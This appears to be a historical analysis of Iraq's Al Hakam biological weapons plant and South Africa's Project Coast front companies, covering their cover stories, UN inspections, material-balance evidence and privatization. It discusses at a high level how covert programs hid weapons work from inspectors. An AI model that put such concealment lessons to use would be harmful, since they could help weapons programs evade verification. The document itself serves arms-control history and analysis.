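Al Hakam, in the desert about 60 km south-west of Baghdad, was Iraq's main factory for biological weapons agents. It made botulinum toxin and anthrax from 1989 until the Gulf War began in January 1991. For most of the next five years, its managers presented it as a producer of animal feed, fertiliser and insecticide. Unlike the Soviet Union, which had built its weapons work into a real drug industry, Iraq built the weapons plant first, and officials developed its civilian purpose later to save it from destruction.

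Two United Nations bodies investigated the plant. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) inspected Iraq's weapons programs from 1991 to 1998. Its successor, UNMOVIC, was created in 1999 and worked in Iraq from November 2002 to March 2003. UNMOVIC's *The Biological Weapons Programme* gives the fullest account, comparing Iraq's changing declarations with the inspectors' findings.

### Building the plant

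Iraq restarted its biological weapons program in 1985 at a chemical weapons complex officially named the State Establishment for Pesticide Production. In 1987 the biologists moved to the security services' Technical Research Centre at Salman Pak, near Baghdad. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, controlled both those services and the Military Industrialization Commission, which ran the country's arms factories.

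Salman Pak was too close to Baghdad for large-scale production. Rehab Taha, the microbiologist who led the group, and Nasser Hindawi, a professor who advised it, chose a 3 by 6 km site on land that the commission owned. According to Iraq, Kamel approved the choice on 24 March 1988, and the date gave the plant its first name, Project 324. But UNMOVIC found three purchases for Project 324 in a 1987 ledger and suspected that planning began that year or in 1986.

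Foreign companies had largely designed and built Iraq's chemical weapons complex, and their presence had exposed its purpose. Iraq built Al Hakam without foreign companies, kept its location secret, and placed its orders through other state bodies. UNMOVIC's *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq*, a summary of the longer history, calls the speed of construction remarkable, with the first production buildings ready by December 1988.

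In 1988 Iraqi biologists asked European manufacturers for three large fermenters, saying they were for single-cell protein, which is yeast or another microbe grown as animal feed. They ordered only one because of the price, and the manufacturer could not get an export licence for it. Iraq therefore first used the animal-feed story with suppliers, three years before any inspector heard it.

Iraq then took the equipment it needed from its own civilian institutions. A vaccine production line came from a veterinary laboratory at Abu Ghraib, and a smaller fermenter came from a disused pilot plant at Al Taji, where Hindawi had worked on single-cell protein around 1980. The veterinary laboratory's director knew that the Technical Research Centre was taking his equipment, but not where it was going. Iraq later told inspectors that the vaccine line had never worked. Hindawi denied this, and the foreign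 supplier said that its dispute with Iraq had been about the building, not the fermenters.

Imports for the program went through a division of the Ministry of Trade whose staff belonged to the Technical Research Centre. A 1986 order stated that the division "will be the civilian cover" for the centre. Kamel approved the spending himself, without the committees that reviewed other industrial projects, and nobody audited it. This kept the secret within a small group but left Al Hakam without the feasibility studies and budget papers that a real civilian factory would have.

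Only about 60 people worked at Al Hakam. Iraq later said that the plant made about 13,600 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,400 litres of concentrated anthrax before production stopped in January 1991.

### Why the plant survived the war

During the Gulf War, coalition aircraft heavily damaged Salman Pak but did not hit Al Hakam. They also struck the veterinary laboratory at Abu Ghraib, whose vaccine line had been moved to Al Hakam more than two years earlier.

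Coalition forces did not bomb Al Hakam in 1991. UNMOVIC attributes this to the secrecy of the plant's construction, which kept coalition planners from identifying it as a weapons site. Iraq had also painted the buildings khaki and added decoys in 1990, but these measures can hardly have mattered if nobody was looking for the plant.

Iraq therefore came out of the war with an undamaged weapons factory. The ceasefire terms in Security Council Resolution 687, adopted in April 1991, required Iraq to declare its biological, chemical and long-range missile programs and accept their destruction. Iraq replied that month that it had no biological weapons or related items.

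In May, Iraq included Al Hakam in a list it sent of sites that handled microbes or had fermenters. Iraq could not be sure how much defectors had revealed, and it probably assumed that the inspectors knew about its imported equipment. Omitting the plant might have been riskier than listing it with an innocent description.

In June and July 1991, Iraq destroyed its stocks of agent, its filled weapons and many of its records. It had decided to admit to military research but not to production. When the first biological inspectors arrived in August, Iraqi officials told them about research at Salman Pak and handed over 90 unopened vials of bacteria. Much like the Soviet "closed legend" of secret defensive research, this partial admission explained some suspicious evidence without exposing the production plants.

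### How the civilian story changed

In its May 1991 declaration, Iraq described Al Hakam as a plant in preparation that might one day make vaccines, single-cell protein or other microbial products. Work in its research building had begun on 4 May, a month after the ceasefire resolution. When inspectors first visited in September, the managers said single-cell protein was the plant's only activity and had started in 1989. The research reports they handed over dated from 1980 to 1983 and had most likely come from the old pilot plant at Al Taji. In November, Iraq said the plant produced enzymes to be dried and added to animal feed.

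More products followed, and the plant really did make some of them:

| Product | When inspectors first heard of it | What Al Hakam made |
|---|---|---|
| Single-cell protein from brewery waste | 1991, as single-cell protein in general | About 20 tonnes, October 1992 to November 1994 |
| Single-cell protein from alcohols | 1991, as single-cell protein in general | About 150 kg |
| Biofertiliser (bacteria that supply crops with nitrogen) | April 1992 | 160 litres, in two batches |
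| Biopesticide (bacteria that kill insects) | December 1992 | 40 to 50 tonnes a year, 1993 to 1995, including the clay carrier |
| Starter cultures for yoghurt, beer and bread | April 1994 | Trial quantities |

The dates come from UNMOVIC's longer history. Its summary lists biopesticide among the inspectors' doubts in September 1991, but Iraq said it did not obtain the bacterial strain until 1992, so the later date is more likely.

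In 1995 Iraq admitted that it had developed single-cell protein as a cover story, to save the buildings and equipment and keep the staff's skills in use. UNMOVIC thinks Iraq added the biopesticide because inspectors were already questioning the protein explanation.

The civilian work became much larger than the weapons work it was meant to hide. Al Hakam grew from about 125 employees in 1993 to 210 by the end of 1995. They worked with university departments, breweries and the agriculture ministry, and put up buildings for a much larger protein plant. UNMOVIC suggests that Iraq may have meant to run Al Hakam as a civilian factory until it needed weapons again. The Soviet government had planned to use Berdsk and Omutninsk in a similar way.

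### What UNSCOM could do, and what it saw in 1991

UNSCOM's authority came from the ceasefire, not from the Biological Weapons Convention, which provides for no inspectors and which Iraq had signed in 1972 but ratified only in June 1991. UNSCOM could enter sites without notice, take samples, question staff and examine records, and it supervised the destruction of whatever was banned. Resolution 715, adopted in October 1991, added long-term monitoring of civilian sites that Iraq might convert to weapons work. The Security Council would not consider easing its ban on Iraqi oil exports until UNSCOM was satisfied. The visitors to Biopreparat had none of these powers and had to negotiate access to individual rooms.

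The team that visited in September 1991 was suspicious from the start. Air-defence units surrounded the site, and some of its buildings looked like bunkers. The production areas were at least a kilometre apart, which was expensive and inconvenient for a feed factory. Al Hakam had no water supply, so water came by lorry. Iraq had built the plant in a hurry, far from any town, and filled it with equipment from other institutions. The inspectors wrote that it could have been planned as the next stage of the weapons program.

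None of this was proof. Iraq had just fought two wars, and a government might put anti-aircraft guns around any factory it valued. When inspectors asked about the distances between buildings, Hindawi said that rules introduced after the war with Iran required them, and that the distances also made it safer to store solvents. When the inspectors asked the head of the state construction company that had worked on the site, he said there were no such rules.

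Al Hakam's ownership was another clue. The plant belonged first to the Technical Research Centre and, after the centre closed in 1991, directly to the Military Industrialization Commission. A plant making chicken feed would more naturally have belonged to the Ministry of Agriculture. But the commission built many things for Iraq's civilian economy, especially under sanctions, so military ownership justified little more than further questions.

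### Why suspicion did not become an accusation

The inspectors took several samples from equipment at Al Hakam in 1991 and sent them to one laboratory, which found no trace of weapons agents. Iraq had cleaned the plant before the inspectors came. UNMOVIC later concluded that wider sampling might have found evidence sooner, and that using more than one laboratory would have made the results more reliable.

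The plant's poor safety equipment also misled the inspectors. They were weapons specialists, used to sealed rooms and filtered air, and they assumed that nobody would grow anthrax in sheds like those at Al Hakam. Iraq later explained that it had accepted a moderate risk of contaminating the air. Inspectors who assume that another government follows their own country's safety standards can wrongly clear a site.

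This mistake continued into 1994. CBW Events describes an inspection whose internal report concluded that Al Hakam could not be used to produce biological weapons. The report also cleared the foot-and-mouth vaccine plant at Al Dawrah, in Baghdad, which had made botulinum toxin in 1990, but it recommended continued monitoring of the sites. According to a former UNSCOM official, the report "infuriated some of the inspectors on the team" as well as UNSCOM's own analysts.

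The inspectors disagreed among themselves about Iraq's story, and until 1995 those who doubted it could not show that Iraq had gone beyond research. An article from the Middle East Policy Council, an American foreign policy organisation, says that on the face of it there was no reason to disbelieve the story, and that the products shown to inspectors were professionally made. That is too generous, given what the inspectors wrote in September 1991. Hindawi overstated the opposite case in a 2003 television interview, saying that he had been told to describe the plant as peaceful but that "the inspectors were not fooled".

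UNSCOM made only one limited inspection of Al Hakam in 1992 and another in 1993. Once regular monitoring began in 1994, inspectors could follow what the plant bought, made and sold over many months.

### Did the feed business make sense?

Taha told the inspectors that Iraq needed between 200,000 and 250,000 tonnes of single-cell protein a year. Al Hakam's planned main fermenter would have made about 500 tonnes, or a quarter of one per cent of the lower figure. Taha said that Iraq had no definite plans beyond the first large vessel.

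Even 500 tonnes a year was optimistic. At the pilot plant's yields, one batch in the planned fermenter would have produced about 500 kg of feed. The inspectors assumed four to seven batches a week, which would give roughly 100 to 180 tonnes a year. The staff had never run the process in a vessel larger than 450 litres, less than a hundredth the size of the planned fermenter.

In its best year, 1993, Al Hakam made 9.8 tonnes of feed from brewery waste, about one part in 20,000 of the stated need. The breweries could not promise a steady supply of waste, because sanctions had cut off spare parts and they were producing at a quarter of their earlier level. Lorries had to carry the waste out to the desert, although some breweries already had equipment that could dry it into feed on site.

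The longer-term plan was to grow yeast on alcohols from the petrochemical industry. Most companies elsewhere had already abandoned protein made from petroleum products. Al Hakam's managers could not give the inspectors a commercial justification for the program or any documents on how the site had been planned.

Some of this has innocent explanations. A pilot plant need not supply a whole country, and a government under embargo may pay more than the world price for feed. Taha said that one purpose of using brewery waste was to keep it out of the rivers, and UNMOVIC accepts that waste treatment could explain why there were no plans for a larger plant. But Iraq was constructing the new buildings to make protein from alcohols, which would not have disposed of any brewery waste.

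Al Hakam did make animal feed. Baghdad University's agriculture college found that the alcohol-based product was suitable for chickens when mixed half and half with ordinary feed. Another institute ran fish-feeding trials and judged only the brewery product suitable. An inspector who tested only whether Al Hakam made animal feed would have concluded that Iraq was telling the truth.

UNMOVIC later wrote that a team inspecting such a plant needs a specialist in the declared industry as well as weapons experts. A specialist in single-cell protein, for instance, might have noticed that the staff were using fermenters to collect yeast from brewery waste when simple tanks would have done, which suggested that the production line was set up for another product.

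### Did the pesticide work?

The biopesticide made more commercial sense. Taha put Iraq's need at 800 tonnes a year, and two planned fermenters could have made 1,000 tonnes. Iraq expected sales from a 500-tonne line to cover the whole site's running costs. The active ingredient was *Bacillus thuringiensis*, a bacterium that farmers in many countries use against caterpillars. It is also a close relative of the anthrax bacterium, and staff who grew and dried it were practising skills they could use for anthrax.

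In June 1995 UNSCOM collected 27 samples from nine points along the production process and sent them to outside laboratories. *Bacillus thuringiensis* kills caterpillars with a protein, and the laboratories looked for the gene for that protein. They found it in only one bacterial colony, grown from the finished product. The other bacteria they tested lacked the gene and so would have been useless as a pesticide.

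Iraq's own quality tests gave similar results. A researcher at Tuwaitha, the state research centre that had developed the product, tested batches on moth larvae. The three batches listed in his July 1995 report killed 13 to 23 per cent of the larvae. He told inspectors that many batches were inactive and that the product was not fit for farm use at that time. He had never contacted Al Hakam to discuss the results.

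Farmers disliked it as well. They had to apply the powder by hand, often with a spoon, one plant at a time, and it drifted away in a cloud. Hindawi said it was unpopular and unprofitable. Al Hakam sold most of it to its own parent, the Military Industrialization Commission, which resold it to the agriculture ministry, so the sales were weak evidence of demand.

UNMOVIC offers an innocent explanation for the missing gene. Some strains of *Bacillus thuringiensis* are unstable and can lose it as they multiply. The single colony that still had the gene shows that Al Hakam had a working strain at some point. UNSCOM took no samples of the original stock, so nobody could tell whether the staff had started with a useless strain or ruined a good one. UNSCOM did not tell Iraq about the missing gene, and the inspectors never learned whether the Iraqi scientists knew.

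The powder also worried inspectors because its particles were small enough to be breathed into the lungs, which is desirable in a weapon but not in a farm product. But the staff had mixed the bacteria with bentonite, a clay, and according to a source of the American-led Iraq Survey Group, only one grade was available in Iraq. UNMOVIC thought the clay probably explained the fine particles better than the drying process did. The staff had planned to make coarser granules after farmers complained, which is also consistent with a badly designed agricultural product.

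UNMOVIC still concludes that the biopesticide was part of the cover story, as Iraq had admitted. The laboratory results alone could not have established this, because a genuine but incompetent biopesticide factory might have produced the same powder.

### The missing growth medium

The strongest evidence came from shipping records. Bacteria need a nutrient mixture called growth medium, which Iraq had bought abroad. Foreign suppliers knew how much they had sold, so Iraq could not hide the amount by destroying its own papers.

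In autumn 1994 UNSCOM tried to draw up a material balance, a comparison of what Iraq had acquired with what it had used and what remained. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the British investigation into the 2003 war, this review strengthened the suspicion that Al Hakam was a weapons plant. It also helped UNSCOM firmly conclude that Iraq's biological declarations were "fundamentally wrong".

Iraq had imported 42 tonnes of growth medium before 1991. Monitoring teams found 22 tonnes unused at several sites, and the other 20 tonnes had been consumed, lost or hidden. These figures come from The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, which summarises a paper by Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, the German inspector who launched and managed the biological monitoring.

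Iraq said that hospitals had used the missing growth medium to diagnose infections, which is a normal use for it. The inspectors rejected this explanation because Iraq had bought types unsuited to diagnosis, and far more than its hospitals needed. They concluded that someone had been growing bacteria on an industrial scale.

Other accounts give different figures. Down To Earth's *Unveiling the horrors* (1995), a news report from the month of Iraq's admission, says that 17 tonnes of medium were missing. If inspectors had by then found the same 22 tonnes, they were counting imports of 39 tonnes and probably traced another three tonnes of purchases later. Accounts from 2003 give a figure of about 2.2 tonnes, the amount whose fate inspectors still could not verify after Iraq had admitted producing weapons agents and explained much of the gap.

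Spillage, spoilage or poor records might explain two missing tonnes out of 42, but they are unlikely to explain the loss of nearly half of everything Iraq had bought.

The balance showed that Iraq was lying about its program as a whole, but not where the bacteria had been grown. Other evidence pointed to Al Hakam. According to The Trench, some of the plant's equipment had design features that did not fit feed production. In May 1995 the plant also held more than 400 kg of a growth medium that made no sense for single-cell protein. UNMOVIC found that Iraq had tried to conceal the program by moving medium from Al Hakam to the veterinary laboratory, where it would have seemed less out of place.

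A material balance was also a poor guide to how much agent Iraq had made. In a report published by the United Nations (1999), UNSCOM said that it could not present a biological material balance because it had no firm basis for either side of the balance. UNMOVIC estimated from fermenter capacity that Al Hakam could have produced at least 21,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin, compared with the 13,600 that Iraq had declared, but it could not show that Iraq had actually made the larger amount.

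### From the confrontation to the demolition

UNSCOM confronted Iraq with its evidence in early 1995, but Iraq kept to its hospital explanation for several months. In July, under pressure over the growth medium, it admitted that Al Hakam had made biological weapons agents in bulk. Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM, announced on 1 July that Iraq had begun to provide information on its secret program.

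Iraq still denied having put the agents into weapons when Hussein Kamel fled the country in August. Iraqi officials could no longer control what he might say, and at meetings in Baghdad from 17 to 20 August they admitted for the first time that they had filled weapons and had used the vaccine plant at Al Dawrah. They later declared 25 missile warheads and 157 aerial bombs, and said they had destroyed them all in 1991. They also handed over a large collection of documents.

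The Trench dates Iraq's admission about weapons to July, but UNMOVIC's more detailed account dates it to August, after Kamel's defection. The order matters for judging how much of the program the defection exposed. Inspectors had already forced Iraq to admit production at Al Hakam a month before the defection, mainly with import figures and interviews. The defection then revealed things they had not found.

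In October 1991 a team of chemical weapons inspectors supervised the destruction of dozens of empty bombs without recognising that they had been made for biological agents. Some had black stripes and an unusual lining, but Iraq described them as chemical munitions, and the inspectors had no reason then to think that biological ones existed.

In an October report (United Nations, 1995), UNSCOM said that much of the new information contradicted Iraq's earlier declarations, and that it would have to revise some of its own assessments.

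Al Hakam kept operating after the July admission. An Iraqi delegation had visited a foreign fermentation plant in June to discuss buying a complete protein factory, and in August the deputy head of the Military Industrialization Commission approved further cooperation. The commission had no obvious reason to continue with a cover story that Iraq had already abandoned. By then the staff may have been trying to finish the factory they had been told to build, or the commission may have wanted to keep the skilled staff together.

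In December 1995 UNSCOM ordered all work at the plant to stop and sealed the production buildings. Iraq demolished the whole complex under UN supervision in 1996. UNMOVIC's history gives both June and July as the date. June is slightly more likely because an UNSCOM mission supervised the destruction of growth medium in May and June, but the demolition may have continued into July.

Physical proof came last, beginning in 1996, when inspectors found raised levels of anthrax spores in soil from places at Al Hakam where Iraq said it had dumped its agents. Laboratories later matched the spores to the strain Iraq had declared and to genetic traces in liquid from bombs that Iraq dug up at a firing range in 2003.

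### The plants that inspectors did not suspect

Iraq had also made weapons agents at two real civilian sites. A foreign company had built the Al Dawrah plant to make foot-and-mouth disease vaccine for livestock, and Iraq used it to produce botulinum toxin for about three months from November 1990. The agricultural research centre at Al Fudaliyah made aflatoxin, a poison from mould, in late 1990 and early 1991.

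Inspectors visited Al Dawrah repeatedly between 1991 and 1995. They recognised that it could produce biological agents but concluded that it was a legitimate plant because they saw no changes to its original design. They took no samples at Al Fudaliyah. They learned what Iraq had done at both sites only when Iraq told them in August 1995.

These sites had a much better cover than Al Hakam. Their buildings and locations made sense for civilian work, and people outside the weapons program had known them for years as civilian institutions. The weapons work there had lasted only a few months and needed few changes. At Al Hakam, Iraq had to justify an entire desert complex, and every new product gave inspectors another claim to check.

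Intelligence tips did not help with any of the three plants. UN member states had sent UNSCOM the names of many suspected sites, but none of those inspected on that basis turned out to have been part of the biological program. All three plants were on the list of civilian facilities that Iraq had submitted in May 1991. Although the list misstated what the plants had done, it gave their correct locations and gave inspectors a reason to return to them.

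### Monitoring from 1995 to 1998

UNSCOM had to account for Iraq's old weapons programs and make sure that civilian laboratories and factories did not start new ones. In a June 1995 report (United Nations, 1995), it explained that the second job depended on the first, because monitors could not know which equipment to watch until they knew what Iraq had owned and where it had gone.

The monitoring teams lived in Iraq and visited sites without warning. They tagged equipment such as dryers so they would notice if anyone moved or altered it, and they checked regular declarations of what each site had made. They began while Iraq was still hiding its past weapons work, and they helped expose it by finding the 22 tonnes of unused growth medium on their early visits.

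According to The Trench, Kraatz-Wadsack writes that the system deterred Iraq from restarting banned work between 1995 and 1998, and that nobody has found evidence of such work from those years. She attributes much of this success to unannounced visits by inspectors who knew the subject and to teams based permanently in the country. She had helped to run the system, but later searches support her main conclusion. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group could go anywhere and question anyone, and it found no sign that Iraq had resumed making biological weapons. American claims before the war that it had done so were mistaken.

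It is harder to say how much of this was due to the inspectors. Sanctions had left Iraq short of money and spare parts, and the Iraq Survey Group concluded that the leadership lost interest in biological weapons after 1996 as the program's facilities decayed. UNMOVIC says only that inspections and sanctions together may have deterred Iraq. Iraq had also just lost Al Hakam, the one factory it had built to make biological weapons, so it would have had to start again with monitors in the country.

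The Iraq Survey Group (2004) found reasons for concern about the years after 1991. Iraqi scientists had learned to make their own growth medium, which would have reduced their dependence on the imports that had exposed them. The group found no direct evidence that anyone had used the new medium to grow anthrax, but it had doubts about the biopesticide work at Al Hakam and suspected that Iraq hoped to resume its weapons program one day.

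UNSCOM left Iraq in December 1998, and no inspectors worked there for almost four years. Some questions were never settled, including whether someone in Iraq had kept a sample from the old program. UNMOVIC could not rule this out, because scientists can grow a large stock of bacteria from a single vial.

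## Project Coast: South African weapons laboratories run as private companies

Project Coast was a secret chemical and biological weapons program that the South African Defence Force started in 1981, under apartheid. On paper, its laboratories belonged to private companies. Delta G Scientific worked on chemicals, Roodeplaat Research Laboratories worked on biological agents and poisons, and a third company, Infladel, handled their money and administration. Wouter Basson, an army doctor, ran the project.

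The biological work broke the Biological Weapons Convention, which South Africa had ratified in 1975. No comparable ban applied to the chemical work at first, because countries did not sign the Chemical Weapons Convention until 1993.

Much of what outsiders know comes from the 1998 hearings of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated apartheid-era abuses, and from Basson's criminal trial. Gould and Folb, who had both taken part in the commission's investigation, combined this testimony with documents and their own interviews in *Project Coast* (2002), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute.

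### Why the military founded companies

The Defence Force first expected help from Armscor, the state arms manufacturer. Armscor officials replied that the task was too sensitive for them (Gould and Folb, *The South African Chemical and Biological Warfare Program*, 2000).

In 1981 the military leadership sent Basson abroad to learn how other countries organised weapons research. He visited facilities in Taiwan and attended a conference in the United States, according to NTI's *South Africa Chemical Overview*. On his return he reported that other countries used civilian fronts for offensive research and brought in secret military laboratories only to turn the results into weapons. He was wrong about the West, where the armed forces developed chemical weapons themselves, but the Defence Force based its program on his report.

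Private companies had practical advantages. South Africa was under sanctions, and a private firm could buy equipment and chemicals that foreign suppliers would not sell to the country's army. The firm's scientists could also talk to colleagues abroad. Daan Goosen, the first head of Roodeplaat, told the commission that military salaries would not have attracted top scientists. State-owned institutes like Biopreparat's would also have given the scientists a civilian affiliation, but would have been less useful for evading sanctions on the state.

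The Defence Force had little civilian oversight by the time Project Coast began. Until 1973, when the government abolished the post, a civilian Defence Secretary had to approve everything the military bought. Gould and Folb think a project like Coast would have been difficult to launch while the post existed.

### Delta G Scientific

The Defence Force founded Delta G as a private chemical company in April 1982. It began with about 25 people in a laboratory at Special Forces headquarters. In 1985 it moved to a new factory at Midrand, between Pretoria and Johannesburg, with four laboratories and three production plants. By mid-1987 it had 165 employees, about 20 of them scientists.

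Its first managing director, Willie Basson, had headed the chemistry department at the University of Pretoria. Philip Mijburgh replaced him in 1986. Mijburgh had served in Wouter Basson's military medical unit and was a nephew of the defence minister, Magnus Malan.

Delta G took on some commercial projects to maintain its front, including a herbicide for sugar cane. Nobody has published what share of its work was commercial. Its main military product was about 20 tons of CR, a tear gas more potent than the one the police normally used. It also made about a ton each of methaqualone and MDMA, both better known as illegal drugs. Gould and Folb found no evidence that it made large amounts of any chemical warfare agent other than tear gas.

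### Roodeplaat Research Laboratories

Roodeplaat dates from November 1982, but the military only asked Goosen to help set up the facility in mid-1983. He was a veterinarian who ran an animal research centre at a Pretoria hospital, and he recruited colleagues. They started in a few offices in a shopping centre, then moved to a 350-hectare site north of Pretoria. The company built the site in stages to avoid attention, starting with the animal centre, and the laboratories were fully working from 1985. The company had a technical staff of 11 graduates and 20 technicians.

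The company described itself as a contract laboratory for medical, veterinary, agricultural and pharmaceutical research. It did some of this work, and its scientists published papers in professional journals. It also secretly researched poisons and disease-causing bacteria, and much of this research was meant for killing individual opponents of the government. Gould and Folb found no sign that it had stockpiled agents in large quantities.

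Several people tried to estimate how much of Roodeplaat's work was commercial:

| Source | Commercial share |
|---|---|
| Gould and Folb's general estimate | About 15 per cent of projects |
| Schalk van Rensburg, a director | 5 per cent of projects at first, rising to about 30 per cent, but no more than 10 per cent of the budget |
| Project files that investigators found after Basson's arrest | 26 of 203, or 13 per cent |

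The figures agree fairly well, although the last one covers only the files that Basson had kept. The budget figure would have been the most useful to an inspector. If van Rensburg was right, at least nine-tenths of the company's spending went on work that had no commercial client.

Roodeplaat did not adopt Good Laboratory Practice, a set of quality rules for safety testing, until just before its privatization in 1991, which made its services harder to sell. A company that really depended on outside clients would have had a strong reason to adopt the rules sooner, although a small laboratory might not have been able to afford to follow them.

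### Protechnik

Jan Lourens, an engineer who had overseen construction of Delta G's factory, founded Protechnik in June 1987. It tested masks, clothing and other equipment that protected soldiers from chemical attack. The Defence Force was its main client, but its staff size and the share of its work done for other customers are unknown.

The military committee in charge of Project Coast had authorised only three front companies: Delta G, Roodeplaat and Infladel. Gould and Folb therefore do not count Protechnik as a front company, though some accounts do. Protechnik was one of several nominally private contractors that depended on military orders. Another, Technotek, looked for materials suitable for protective clothing.

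Protective work is lawful under both the biological and the chemical treaty, so Protechnik's declared business was legitimate. However, some of its shareholders were holding companies that also had stakes in Delta G, and its chief executive, Lourens, also oversaw the manufacture of assassination devices, for which he later sought amnesty from the commission. An inspector could have correctly concluded that Protechnik tested protective equipment without discovering what Lourens did elsewhere.

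### Who owned the companies

Roodeplaat issued equal shares to four of its directors. At the same time, each of them signed a share transfer form, leaving the date and the new owner's name blank. Anyone holding the forms could fill them in and take over the company. The share register would have shown four scientists as the owners, but all four understood that the state was paying for the laboratory, and none expected to profit from the shares.

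Infladel, founded in June 1984, passed money from the Secret Defence Fund to both laboratories. Two other companies owned the laboratories' land. Around 1990, Sefmed Information Services and D. John Truter, a financial consultancy, took over Infladel's work.

From late 1989, a holding company called Medchem, of which Mijburgh was a director, owned 75 per cent of Delta G's shares. WPW Investments, registered in the Cayman Islands, owned half of Medchem. A forensic auditor concluded that Basson was WPW's ultimate beneficiary. Basson denied it, and the judge at his trial found that the WPW companies had always acted in the interests of the Defence Force.

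The directors' careers would have been easier to trace than the shareholdings. Many of the people who ran the companies had served under Basson in the medical unit that supported Special Forces. Hennie Jordaan, a senior chemist at Delta G, recalled seeing a photograph at Mijburgh's home of young men in army boots and boxer shorts, most of them holding heavy firearms. The men included Basson, Mijburgh, Lourens and Wynand Swanepoel, a Special Forces dentist who took over Roodeplaat in 1986. A contract laboratory might well hire one former soldier as a manager, but several supposedly unrelated firms are much less likely to all choose their managers from the same small unit.

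### What the scientists knew

Scientists at Delta G signed secrecy agreements and went through extensive security checks, so they should have known that the military was involved. Beyond that, their knowledge varied. Staff removed the labels from raw materials on arrival and gave the materials code names. Managers never told the head of production what his plant was making, though he could often work it out. The code name for methaqualone made it sound like a catalyst for an oil refinery, in case the plant's operators asked.

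Gerald Cadwell worked on tear gas at Delta G and believed that the company did nothing more dangerous. He changed his mind when he found a bottle of sodium cyanide while clearing up after a fire in 1984. Lucia Steenkamp did AIDS-related doctoral research there and reported to Basson every four months. She thought he represented Armscor and did not know that the military had founded the company.

Secrecy was weaker outside the laboratories. South Africa had few Afrikaans-speaking scientists, and many of them knew roughly what both companies did. They jokingly called Delta G "the secretive organisation". An inspector might have learned more from the scientists' university colleagues than from the companies' junior staff.

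At Roodeplaat, van Rensburg chaired the committee that approved animal experiments. The role required him to see proposals for military projects, and he said he had deduced that the commercial work was a cover. Goosen said that he and his colleagues had agreed early on not to ask whom the military intended to poison.

Roodeplaat's scientists gave different accounts of its contraceptive vaccine project. Van Rensburg said Basson had told him the vaccine was for female soldiers of UNITA, an Angolan rebel movement that South Africa supported. He was sceptical, but thought the military was unlikely to misuse the research soon because useful results were at least ten years away. Goosen told the commission that the aim was to give the vaccine to black South African women without their knowledge. The chief researcher, Riana Bornman, denied knowing about this aim or that the project was military.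 The company never produced a usable vaccine.

These scientists had good reason to play down what they had known, as did the former Biopreparat staff who claimed ignorance. Steenkamp's account is easier to believe than most, because she was researching AIDS and so had little reason to suspect a weapons program. The directors of Roodeplaat had seen the military projects and could not plausibly claim ignorance.

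### How secrecy weakened the state's control

A committee that included the heads of the Defence Force and its medical service was supposed to supervise Project Coast. Daniel Knobel, the surgeon-general from 1988, said its members did not want to know which people or countries Basson dealt with, or the details of his foreign bank accounts. Their main concern was to keep foreign suppliers from discovering that they were dealing with the South African military.

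This left the committee with few ways to check what Basson did. The companies' auditor testified that only Basson knew what substances the project bought, what they cost and whether anyone used them. Roodeplaat's audits did not check whether its purchases had arrived. Its directors needed the surgeon-general's approval for any spending outside their budget, but could reach him only through Basson. The project also avoided the Defence Force's normal accounting and the security checks required for secret projects.

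The state therefore had trouble knowing what it was paying for. Gould and Folb could not explain the tons of methaqualone and MDMA as chemical weapons, and they write that the drugs' purpose remains unknown. The trial judge accepted that the project had built prototype weapons containing methaqualone, which may account for some of the methaqualone produced. The project supposedly dumped its drugs and chemical agents at sea in January 1993, but Delta G delivered a final batch of MDMA to Basson the following month.

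Some staff and agents did private business on the side. Several Delta G employees tried to make a chemical in the marketing manager's garage to earn extra money, and started a fire that nearly destroyed his house. Jerry Brandt, who ran a purchasing company for the project, was on a buying trip in 1990 when American authorities arrested him for trying to export microchip-making equipment to Hungary. Basson paid his airfare back to the United States for sentencing and went with him to court. The Hungarian deal had no obvious connection with chemical or biological weapons, but it could have drawn American investigators to the project.

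Basson's superiors may have preferred not to know, but Gould and Folb warn that the picture of him acting alone could be an attempt to protect people higher up. They quote a 1991 paper on the sale of Roodeplaat, written by Basson and signed by the finance minister, the chief of the Defence Force and Malan. In it, Basson complained that the company's scientists, who were "not trained to think strategically", were worried by Western efforts to ban chemical and biological weapons. The men who signed it must have known that such a ban would affect Roodeplaat's work.

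The companies were only one cause of the weak supervision. The government had abolished the civilian post of Defence Secretary years earlier, and Basson had direct access to powerful generals. Secret programs can also escape auditors without private companies, as Iraq's did at Al Hakam. But Al Hakam remained state property, whereas South Africa had put its laboratories in the names of private individuals and companies, which made it much easier for insiders to take them over.

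### How insiders profited from privatization

According to Gould and Folb, the project's planners had expected from the start to privatize the companies after about eight years. In 1988 they reorganized the companies' accounts to prepare them for sale. The Defence Force later cancelled its research contracts, and on 30 August 1991 it "sold" Delta G and Roodeplaat to their managers and workers. A parliamentary committee that included four cabinet ministers did not receive a submission on the matter until September. Gould and Folb's later book dates Delta G's privatization to 1990, perhaps because its shares changed hands in stages.

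The forensic auditor worked out what Delta G had cost the state:

| Item | Cost in millions of rand |
|---|---|
| Buildings, equipment and other fixed assets | About 40 |
| Operations | About 50.5 |
| Privatization | 37 |
| Total | About 127.5 |

The state had therefore spent almost as much on giving up Delta G as on building and equipping it. Mijburgh made a profit of about 15 million rand. Some of the staff also received shares.

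Because the state had hidden its ownership, outsiders could not easily see that public property was changing hands. Delta G also had commercial value. Sentrachem, a large South African chemical group, bought it in 1993 to strengthen its own research, according to Chemistry International.

The state also lost track of some of the scientists and their materials. In 2002 Goosen offered the FBI bacterial strains from the program for $5 million and permission for himself, 19 associates and their families to settle in the United States. The FBI turned him down and said the strains were obsolete. Gould, writing in the Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, argued that Goosen's conduct showed the need for independent civilian oversight of such scientists.

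### How the program came to light

Earthlife Africa, an environmental group, began to suspect Delta G in early 1992, after finding that the factory had polluted a stormwater drain with toxic phenols. The pollution gave outsiders a reason to ask what the factory made, but it was not evidence of weapons work, because phenols are common industrial chemicals and the company's herbicide belongs to the same family.

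The Office for Serious Economic Offences, which investigated major fraud, began its own inquiry in 1992. Its head, Jan Swanepoel, later confirmed that it was examining a "flow of funds connected with an army project", the Mail & Guardian reported. As nominally private firms, Delta G and Roodeplaat were more exposed to complaints about pollution and questions about money than a military laboratory, which could have refused to answer them on grounds of national security.

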